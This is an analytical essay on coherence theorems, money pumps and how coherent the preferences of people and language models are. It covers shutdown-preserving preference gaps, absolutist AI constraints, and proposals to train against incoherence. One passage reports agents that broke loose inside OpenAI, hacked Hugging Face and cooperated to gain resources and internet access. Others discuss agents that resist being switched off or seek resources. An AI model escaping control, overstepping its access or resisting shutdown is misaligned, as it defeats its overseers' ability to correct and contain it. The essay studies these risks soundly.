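The zero reward along the way is essential. If steps can have nonzero rewards, any table of values for the states at each time is consistent with some set of rewards, because the reward for each step can be set to the value of the state before it minus the value of the state after it. With enough freedom in choosing the rewards, one can also make any policy optimal by giving its next action a larger reward than the future could be worth.

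### What readers of the theorem objected to

The theorem assumes that values belong to the final state, but it constructs the values themselves from the agent's choices, in the numbering at the last step of the proof. One commenter was therefore only half right to complain that the theorem begs the question by starting with values on outcomes, when coherence theorems are supposed to derive a utility function from preferences.

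The same commenter suspected that people were switching between two claims. The theorems support the claim that some utility function describes a capable system, but the argument for danger depends on the claim that the system optimizes something people would recognize, such as money or territory. One of the authors replied that developers will train systems to use such resources efficiently, because people care about them and can measure them. That author now prefers a different answer, that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximized a utility function over things far away from it. This again assumes a system that already has long-term aims.

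Steve Byrnes pointed out a case in which the theorem is trivial, and the reply began by calling this "technically correct." Suppose the agent always starts in the same state and no two paths lead to the same state. Each final state then has only one path leading to it, so whatever the agent does is the best way to reach the state it ends up in.

Another commenter got the same result with the two doors. If the final state records which door the robot used, "Room A by the front door" and "Room A by the side door" are different final states. The robot can then strictly prefer Room A after entering by the front door and Room B after entering by the side door. So the assumption that only the final state counts restricts nothing unless different pasts can lead to the same state, or at least to states the agent values equally.

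### Counting goals, and caring about resources

Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about when most goals favour seeking power, shows how much depends on this restriction. Turner takes an agent's preferences over outcomes, relabels the outcomes in every possible way, and counts how many of the resulting agents would choose a given action.

For example, suppose a robot can step into a cupboard or a hall, where it then presses one of three buttons. Each button takes it to a different room if it is in the hall, but does nothing if it is in the cupboard.

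| What the robot cares about | Possible outcomes | Outcomes it can reach only through the hall | Share of favourites that favour the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it ends up | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Which actions it took | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |

If each place is equally likely to be the robot's favourite, the robot will probably choose the hall, from which it can reach more places. If its favourite is a sequence of actions, the hall has no advantage, because three sequences begin with each choice. Turner concludes that coherence over histories of actions and observations provides no evidence about what an agent will do, while coherence over states can make it more likely that the agent stays alive and keeps its options open, which is the shift in probabilities Grace was looking for.

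But it depends on treating the relabelled goals as equally likely, and developers don't choose goals at random. It also depends on how one counts states. If a lamp in the cupboard showed which button the robot had pressed, the cupboard would also have three final states, and the hall would lose its advantage.

Turner thinks that goal-directedness arises more naturally from coherence over resources. In a strategy game, players can build and rebuild almost anything by spending resources. Their options much later depend mainly on how much they have of a few resources, such as wood and gold, so players with quite different long-term plans all want them. Paying 100 gold for a bridge that was available for 60 makes the rest of almost any plan harder, so an observer can recognize the waste without knowing the player's plan.

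Coherence over resources therefore rules out more behaviour than coherence over histories, since a utility function over histories could reward the overpayment itself. It also requires assuming that the player wants something beyond the purchase and that gold will help to get it. Turner notes that money is useless to someone alone near Alpha Centauri, though remaining time to live is still useful. So a good theorem should derive what counts as a resource from the way the world is connected, instead of starting from a list. That would also help with the measuring-stick problem, which is that an observer may not know which resource a system values. Turner offers a plan for such a theorem, but the theorem itself is still missing.

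### How finely may one describe outcomes?

The door and the lamp illustrate a problem with every money pump. Nora, who paid a cent to keep her cup of coffee, could have refused by treating "this cup, less a cent, when I could have had it for free" as a separate outcome. If agents can always draw such distinctions, no pump works, and every sequence of choices is compatible with preferences that contain no cycles.

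To prevent this, Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. John Broome had proposed a similar rule, under which two outcomes are different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The rules disagree when rationality requires a gap in someone's preferences, so that they neither prefer one outcome nor are indifferent. If a life as a monk and a life as an explorer are so different that nobody could rationally rank them, Broome's rule would treat them as the same outcome, while Gustafsson's would treat them as different because rationality doesn't require indifference between them.

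Nora's cups also seem to be a problem for Gustafsson's rule. If nobody can taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, perhaps rationality requires indifference within each pair. The rule would then treat the one-lump and two-lump cups as the same outcome, and likewise the two-lump and three-lump cups, but not the one-lump and three-lump cups. Gustafsson answers that a drinker can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly. For example, the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup, but the two-lump cup doesn't.

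The rule stops Nora only if it is irrational to care about having had the chance to keep the cup for free. Gustafsson's argument from sunk costs doesn't obviously apply, since she pays at the first offer, before she has lost anything. He replies that if she looks ahead, she knows she would go on to trade the cup away. She could therefore never rationally expect to keep it for free, and she should already treat that chance as gone.

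This reply has force against someone who decides each step afresh, but it assumes that the past gives her no reason to stick to a plan. The money pumps for completeness and independence depend on decision-tree separability, which makes the same assumption about choices. Gustafsson's rule extends that assumption to what an agent may care about.

In decision theory, agents can usually care about anything as long as their preferences are coherent. Gustafsson acknowledges that his rule departs from this purely formal approach by adding a substantive claim about what it is rational to care about. Without some such claim, the axioms don't seem to forbid anything. But if the axioms depend on such a claim, an agent that breaks them may be at fault for what it cares about, and need not have wasted anything by its own standards.

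A rule of rationality is the wrong kind of support for predictions about AI, because a system could care about its route to an outcome whether or not it should. Evidence about training is more useful. In 2026 a commenter replied to Shah that reinforcement learning usually grades systems on later outcomes, so it would weed out a system that ran in circles even if doing so maximized some utility function over histories. The commenter pointed to the agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI that summer and hacked the company Hugging Face. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of these agents working together to gain resources and internet access.

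That is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue outcomes. As another commenter pointed out, it is also the extra premise Shah had asked for. Coherence describes what a competent agent does if it cares about outcomes, and the facts about training are a reason to think that trained systems do.

### Which restriction does the work?

Coherence restricts behaviour when the agent doesn't care which of two routes it took to the same result, not because its utility is additive. The twitching robot maximizes a sum of rewards, but its behaviour could be anything. In the toy theorem, only the final state has value, so there is nothing to add up, yet coherence still rules out some policies.

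Indifference to history is not enough to make an agent goal-directed in the worrying sense. For example, a robot might care only about the final state and want to be switched off in it. An agent can also have goals while caring about history. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably along the way. Bob makes long-term plans, but he rules out ways of getting out of debt that would require him to act dishonourably.

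Would an agent still seek resources if its values were not additive, or if it could have enough? Suppose three agents can order left or right shoes at £10 each, and each order has an independent 90% chance of arriving. Each agent must place all its orders at once. The first agent wants one complete pair and nothing more. The second assigns a value of 1 to having at least one left shoe and a value of 1 to having at least one right shoe, whether or not it has the other. The third assigns a value of 1 to every shoe. With £40, the first agent orders two left shoes and two right shoes, which gives it a (1 − 0.1²)² = 0.9801 chance of getting a pair.

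Each agent starts with £20 and can repeatedly take another £20, with a 1% chance each time of losing everything and getting no shoes.

| Expected utility with | £20 | £40 | £60 | £80 | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete pair | 0.81 | 0.9801 | 0.9980 | 0.9998 | £60 |
| One left, one right, counted separately | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 1.9998 | £40 |
| Every shoe | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.2 | £1,980 |

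The first agent's values are not additive, since a single shoe is worth nothing to it, but it still triples its money. It stops at £60 because 99% of 0.9998 is less than 0.9980. The second agent's utility is additive over the two kinds of shoe, and it stops even sooner. Both agents stop because they have enough, whether or not their values are additive. The third agent goes on to £1,980 because each additional shoe is worth as much to it as the last.

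A sum over time can have the same effect as the third agent's sum over shoes. Unlike the robot that only follows its list, a robot whose goal is to twitch as many times as possible over its lifetime has a use for spare parts, electricity and protection from anyone who might switch it off.

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues that the general claim that most goals lead to seeking resources is too vague to predict much. The shoe example partly supports this, since all three agents seek resources but take very different amounts of risk to get them. Having enough also limits resource-seeking less than it seems to. If the extra £20 came without any risk, even the agent that wants a single pair would keep taking it, because each further order would make it slightly more certain of getting that pair.

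## Which conditions do real agents violate, and does it cost them?

People and AI systems violate nearly all of these conditions, but most of the violations don't leave them worse off. The harmful ones are mainly random errors, answers that change with the wording of a question, and reversals by agents that decide anew at each step.

| Condition | Who violates it | Can a trader profit? | Would training or competition remove it? |
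|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | People and language models, mostly between options of similar value | Yes, usually by small sums | In part |
| Completeness | Probably many people, and some AI agents by design | Not if the agent remembers what it turned down | Ordinary training might, but a suitable reward can preserve the gaps |
| Independence across states | Many people, and some proposed AI designs | Yes if the agent decides afresh, no if it keeps to its plans | Training on average reward pushes towards independence |
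| Independence across goods and times | Nearly everyone | Not if the agent ranks whole baskets and histories consistently | No clear reason to |
| Thomsen condition | Anyone with preferences like Tom's | No | No clear reason to |
| Solvability | Anyone choosing among whole items | No | No, since the cause is the set of options |
| Archimedean condition | Anyone who gives one value absolute priority | No, but the agent may give up a great deal to avoid tiny risks | Competition might |

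### Transitivity

A cycle in someone's choices need not come from cyclic preferences. Someone who likes three things equally and picks at random from each pair will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices in 1969, but *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found them mostly between options of nearly equal value. Once researchers allow for random errors, large violations of transitivity are rare. The small sums that a trader could have extracted from household food purchases are consistent with this.

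The best-known evidence on large language models comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and many versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, all released before 2025. Each model chose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked most questions ten times, and with the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a utility function that allows a model to sometimes choose the outcome with the lower utility.

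In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) finds similar results in seven newer models (including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini), whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But the paper also reports "a utility-behavior gap" in its subtitle, which matters because a trader can exploit a preference only if the agent acts on it.

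Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, think this overstates the models' coherence, because one can fit a utility function to many sets of choices. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent values should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

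On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step sequences never went down. In the table, "reasoning" means that the model worked through the question before answering.

| Model | Sequences that never went down | Correct when comparing two versions directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 99.2% |
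| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 58.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 41.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 95.8% |

So a model's preferences may form a cycle in which it prefers an improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A.

The test is strict, because a single small dip makes a whole sequence fail. If a model's true chances of choosing two neighbouring versions were 50% and 55%, and its answers were independent, 20 trials of each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. Such random errors can't explain most of the failures, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, and most of the choice rates were close to 0% or 100%. They also argue that random errors would spread evenly over topics, whereas the failures cluster in religion and personal freedom. This argument is weaker,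 because near-ties might cluster there too.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a utility function can predict most choices between very different outcomes even if a model handles small improvements badly. Handling them badly matters for the money pump, though, because the pump works by making an option slightly worse.

A trader can exploit errors even without a stable cycle. Suppose a model values a mug and a pen almost equally and picks between them at random. The trader repeatedly offers to swap the item the model has for the other one, for a fee of a penny. If the model accepts half of 100 offers, it loses about 50p. Each loss stays small because the model is more likely to refuse a higher fee. The model can prevent all these losses by keeping what it has unless the alternative is clearly better. A firm whose agents make millions of trades would have good reason to adopt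 that rule.

### Completeness

Forced choices are a poor test of completeness, because a model must pick an option even if it prefers neither. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness and find that it increases with model size. In close cases, some models pick "A" whichever outcome has that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, and averaging over both orders of the options improves the fit of the utilities. But a model with incomplete preferences might behave the same way.

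We can distinguish indifference from a gap by slightly changing one option, as with Omar's violin and telescope, and the seven-step sequences contain such changes. A model with a gap between an outcome and some other statement might keep choosing the outcome at the same rate even as it improved. Claude Opus 4.6's average choice rate is nearly flat across the seven versions. A flat sequence counts as coherent, so the model's high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. We can't infer gaps from the average, though, because a model that strongly prefers one side would also give flat results.

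Two other papers use "completeness" to mean something else. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation when a model says it can't decide or when its answer changes with the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measures how likely a model is to answer with one of the permitted letters, so a model could score perfectly even if its preferences had many gaps.

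Elliott Thornley, whose policy protects Omar from being pumped, wants to create gaps on purpose so that people can switch AI agents off. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (whole courses of events) of the same length. Suppose such an agent collects coins and could pay one coin to disable its off switch. Paying would leave it with one coin fewer than it would otherwise have had in a run of the same length, whether that run is short or long. It doesn't prefer long runs to short ones, so a longer run wouldn't make up for the lost coin, and it doesn't pay.

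In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents of this kind to move around small grids. Each agent chose how long a run would last. They rewarded it for collecting a large share of the coins available in a run of that length, and reduced the reward when it kept choosing the same length. The best strategy was therefore to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible each time, and the agents learned to do roughly this.

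Ordinary training would probably not leave a gap in a system's preferences between long and short runs. If the system gets one total score for each run, those scores rank all runs against each other, whatever their length. Thornley's reward avoids this, and an agent with the resulting gaps can protect itself from traders by remembering what it has turned down. Competition is a greater danger to the design, because agents that resist being switched off may outlast those that don't, even if the latter never lose money to traders.

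### Independence across states

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. They also asked them to choose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which are the same two options at a quarter of the probability. In the first choice 80% took the smaller prize, and in the second 65% took the larger one, so at least 45% of the people must have reversed their preference, as Iris does.

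Random errors alone would not easily produce this pattern. If everyone were equally likely to make an error, and did so less than half the time, errors would bring both results closer to 50% but leave both majorities on the same side. The pattern is also stable enough that theorists have developed theories to account for it.

The violation may be smaller than it looks. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that, for four lotteries of this kind, changing the mixing probabilities in the independence axiom by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the axiom with a well-known theory that predicts such choices. It doesn't extend the result to all lotteries. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) instead lets people care about what they would have got had they chosen otherwise. The choices between 3,000 and 4,000 then satisfy independence.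 This may well describe how people feel, but as with Allais's example, describing outcomes in more detail also means that the axiom rules out fewer choices.

There is much less evidence about independence in language models. Mazeika and colleagues compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its prizes. The gap between the two shrank as models got larger. They found the same for events without stated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election was about the average of the utilities of victories by the individual candidates.

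Tak and colleagues tested the independence axiom directly, and report that models that reason before answering satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often. But in their independence questions, they told the models to maximize monetary gain. One sample question offers a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in either case. A model can pass by following the instruction and choosing the larger prize. Iris would also choose the $30 option, so this question can't detect preferences like hers.

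They also found that most of the models they tested nearly always prefer to bet on an urn with equal numbers of winning and losing balls than on an urn with unknown numbers. This preference is far stronger than the usual human one. It doesn't by itself violate the sure-thing principle, because a model might believe that the unknown urn holds fewer winning balls. Ellsberg ruled out such explanations by asking for two choices, but the sample questions pay out only on red. One model, Olmo3-7B instruct, seemed indifferent between the urns, but it was mostly choosing by the order of the options.

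Training may reduce stable violations, because ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to raise its average reward over many attempts. That average weights each result by how often it happens, so a system that turned down gambles with a higher average reward to avoid variation would score worse. This pushes systems towards maximizing expected reward in situations like those in training, though the effect depends on how developers define the reward.

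### Agents with absolute constraints

Some designers would choose a reward that doesn't have this effect. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes AI systems that refuse certain acts however much good those acts would do. If a system concludes that killing millions of people is for the best, it is much more likely that its goals are wrong than that its conclusion is right, so a firm prohibition would be a useful safeguard.

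The simplest such system would minimize its expected violations of duty and consider the value of outcomes only to break ties. This violates the Archimedean condition, because no amount of value can make up for a violation. It satisfies independence, because the system averages both quantities over states in the usual way. But the system could do almost nothing, since even driving to the supermarket carries some risk of killing someone.

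Barrington therefore has the system round expected violations. If a killing counts as 1 and the system rounds to the nearest tenth, a 1% risk of killing someone counts as 0. The system can then drive to the supermarket if the trip is worth the risk. The rounding also makes the system violate the sure-thing principle. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

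| | Loaded chamber (1%) | Empty chamber (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Don't pull | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie wouldn't pull the trigger if he knew the chamber was loaded, because he has a duty not to kill, or if he knew it was empty, because he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, so he rounds his 1% risk of killing her down to zero and pulls the trigger if enough other lives are at stake.

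Suppose a friend is about to tell Ronnie, for free, whether the chamber is loaded. Ronnie can foresee that he won't pull the trigger whatever he hears, so he would pay the friend to keep quiet and then pull it. He could have had the same result without paying by deciding to pull the trigger whatever the friend said.

Barrington responds to such arguments by pointing out that absolutists don't judge acts only by their outcomes, so giving up value to respect a duty doesn't make them worse off by their own standards. This is a fair answer here, because once Ronnie had heard that the chamber was loaded, pulling would certainly have killed Amber, and he may think avoiding that choice is worth a fee. If he kept to his plan, which protected Iris, he would save the fee but knowingly kill Amber, which is what the constraint was supposed to prevent.

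Rounding small risks to zero causes another problem. If a system takes a hundred separate 1% risks of killing someone, it rounds each to zero, but the chance of at least one death is 63%. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once a system has taken risks. The system's choices would then depend on past risks that caused no harm, which decision-tree separability forbids.

Barrington describes two ways to train a system without removing the constraint. Developers could punish the system for taking an unacceptable risk, such as prescribing a headache pill with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives. Or they could train one part of the system to maximize reward and another to veto its riskier proposals. Under either method, the constrained behaviour earns the most reward, so training gives the system no reason to drop it. The argument about training is convincing,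 but competition could still favour systems without constraints, because an absolutist system turns down some profitable projects that a less scrupulous competitor will take on.

### Goods and money

Nearly everyone violates independence across goods. A diner, for example, may want red wine with beef and white wine with fish. No trader can exploit her as long as she ranks whole meals consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithmic curve often fits a language model's utility for different amounts of one good, so each extra unit adds less than the last. Each outcome in that test contained only one kind of good, so the curves don't show whether a model values a bundle of different goods at the sum of their separate values.

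Ford and colleagues tested the stronger condition of quasilinear utility, which means that utility is the value of an item minus its price. They gave short descriptions of a user's tastes to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.6 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model then estimated the most the user would pay for a particular flight, flat or hotel room. In separate questions, it estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to be indifferent between it and another. If utility is quasilinear, the answers to the second kind of question follow from the answers to the first.

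All six models failed. The best-fitting values still differed from the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and flats, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotel rooms. Ford and colleagues also compared the two kinds of question and found a statistically clear mismatch in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of cases, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

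Failing this test doesn't make an agent exploitable. Kit would fail it too, and his score is the value of his pizza (0 for anchovy, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom) plus the square root of the pounds he has left. With £9 and an anchovy pizza, he would pay up to £5 for a pepperoni pizza and up to £8 for a mushroom one, a difference of £3. But if he could have the pepperoni pizza for free, he would pay up to £5 to have the mushroom one instead, since 2 + √4 = 1 + √9. Suppose the mushroom pizza costs £4 and the pepperoni pizza is free. Subtracting each price from the most he would pay gives £5 for the pepperoni and £4 for the mushroom, but Kit rightly prefers the mushroom, which gives him a score of 2 + √5, or about 4.24, instead of 4.

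Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their test excludes such effects of wealth. But a hotel room is a small expense for most people, so wealth can hardly explain errors of a fifth of its price or more. Inconsistent estimates are a more likely explanation. The errors would hurt the user the model is advising, because a booking program might choose a different room depending on how it queried the model. They are not evidence about the models' own preferences.

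### Time

People also violate independence across dates. In a study published in 1987, the economist George Loewenstein asked students to plan dinners for three weekends, one at a good French restaurant and the others at home. Asked whether to have the French dinner on the first or second weekend, 84% chose the second. When both plans replaced the third weekend's meal at home with a lobster dinner, more than half chose the first. At least a third of the students must have reversed their choice, even though the third weekend was the same in both plans and so would cancel in any sum over weekends.

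The students probably prefer to spread out fine dinners because two in a row are less of a treat. A student who ranks whole sequences of dinners this way loses nothing by it, so better-trained or more competitive students would have no reason to drop the preference.

Hyperbolic discounting is another departure, and it can be costly. People often discount the future this way, caring a lot about a one-day delay now but hardly at all about an extra day a month from now. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts delayed by up to five years, and found that hyperbolic curves fitted better as models grew. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment t days away by 1 + 0.2t, and owns a claim to £100 in 30 days.

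1. Today the claim is worth 100/7, or about 14.3, and £110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2, or about 15.3. The agent pays 50p to swap the first for the second.
2. On day 30, £100 now is worth 100, and £110 tomorrow is worth only 110/1.2, or about 91.7. The agent pays another 50p to swap back.

It has paid £1 to end up with the claim it started with. On each day, its ranking can be written as a sum with one term for each date, but the ranking changes as time passes, which violates dynamic consistency. An agent that looked ahead would refuse the first swap. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore lose an agent money even though its values are additive, while the students lose nothing by having non-additive preferences over dinners.

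### Thomsen, solvability and the Archimedean condition

The Thomsen condition is hard to test on people because it requires exact indifference. Researchers more often test double cancellation or check whether a sum of separate terms fits people's answers. In 1967 Tversky asked 11 prisoners to price gambles for cigarettes or sweets, varying the prize and the chance of winning it. A sum of one term for the prize and one for the chance fitted their prices well. We would expect this from people who multiply the value of a prize by a weight for its probability, because their ranking is additive in the same way as the gardener's.

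Passing a small test of this kind proves little. Three amounts of bread and three of cheese make nine baskets. If someone always wants more of each and is never indifferent, there are 42 ways to rank the baskets. Only 6 violate double cancellation, so a ranking picked at random from the 42 would pass six times out of seven. Larger grids are more demanding, but they also give people more chances to make mistakes. Any violations such tests find do no more harm than Tom's did.

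Solvability often fails when people choose among whole cars or whole loaves, and no amount of training would change that.

The Archimedean condition is difficult to test. Tak and colleagues tested continuity, a related condition, by offering models a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble between $30 and $10. They raised the chance of the $30 in steps of 5%, and a consistent model should switch to the gamble only once. Buchanan and Foster found that models respond smoothly to gradual changes in the risk and return of an investment. Neither test involves anything a model might refuse to trade for money, so a model could pass both and still give absolute priority to not killing people. As with the official and the bridge, any finite set of that model's choices would also fit a very large but finite weight on lives.

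An agent with absolute priorities satisfies all the conditions that money pumps test if it uses ordinary expected values within each priority. It may still spend everything it has on reducing a tiny risk. That isn't a waste by its own standards, but it would be a serious handicap in a market.

### Errors, limited computation or preferences?

Whether more computation would remove a violation depends on the violation's cause. Suppose an agent turns down £5 now that would have led to £20 three rounds later. It may be impatient, or it may not have looked three rounds ahead. More computation would change its choice only in the second case. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate such causes by estimating a model's preferences together with its random lapses, its tendency to repeat itself, its discounting and how far ahead it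 plans.

A simpler check is to give a model more time to reason. In the tests by Ajayi and colleagues, reasoning raised the share of coherent sequences from 25% to 58% for GPT-5.4-Nano and from 41% to 59% for GPT-5.4. This suggests that many of their violations come from too little reasoning before answering. But for another model, GLM-4.5, the share fell from 80% to 71%. Larger models were not always more coherent either, since GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning.

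Buchanan and Foster studied what twelve models choose when they must answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The models ranked investments consistently and almost never violated transitivity. But moving an investment within the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse than one of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured it. These shifts changed a model's choice only when the model was close to indifferent. The violations are stable, since they recur whenever the list is arranged the same way, but it would be odd to call them preferences. A trader who knew about them could put the offer he wanted the model to accept in the favoured place.

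Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely. So training can install preferences as well as remove mistakes, depending on what developers reward.

### Penalizing incoherence

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes rewarding coherence directly. A developer would ask a model many invented questions, measure how far its answers depart from the axioms of a representation theorem, and penalize the departures during training. Nobody would have to provide correct answers. If the penalty reached zero, the theorem would guarantee that some utility function or set of probabilities fitted the model's answers. Andrews describes three such penalties but reports no training experiment.

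One penalty is the largest sure profit per pound staked that a bettor could make from the model's probabilities. Vera, who gave Stewball a 20% chance, Molly 30%, and one or the other of them 60%, lost £10 on stakes of £300, so her penalty is 1/30. No other set of bets would make a larger sure profit per pound from her. Changing each of her three probabilities by 1/30, to about 23.3%, 33.3% and 56.7%, would make them consistent.

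Another penalty, for purchases, is the smallest fraction by which we must shrink a shopper's budgets, when working out what her choices reveal, to remove the contradictions. The shopper who twice spent £5 when the other basket cost £4 would get a penalty of 0.2, because with budgets of £4 she no longer reveals a strict preference for either basket. According to Andrews, an earlier study found that GPT-3.5 averaged below 0.003, better than people in comparable experiments. But the study used only two goods at a time, which makes contradictions harder to find. Another study found that telling a model to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert, made its purchases less consistent.

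The remaining penalty concerns investments that pay different amounts in different states of the world. It is zero only if the model's choices fit a single set of probabilities and a single utility function with diminishing returns. Andrews notes that this rules out the preferences of the homeowner who needs money more after a flood and of people who choose as in Ellsberg's example. He suggests weaker versions of the penalty for developers who want to allow such preferences.

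The first penalty requires probabilities to add up, and the third requires utility to be a sum over states. The second, the penalty for purchases, doesn't require additivity. Tom could score zero on it despite violating the Thomsen condition, and Sam could score zero even though his purchases don't fit quasilinear utility. None of the three penalties would train a model to value goods or moments in time separately.

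Andrews stresses that a coherent model may still have terrible goals. Training away incoherence could make such a model more effective at pursuing them. It could also remove violations that developers want to keep. A penalty for breaking the axioms of expected utility would push an absolutist system like Ronnie to give up either its rounding or its duty, so a developer who wants both coherence and firm constraints has to decide which choices to exempt from the penalty.
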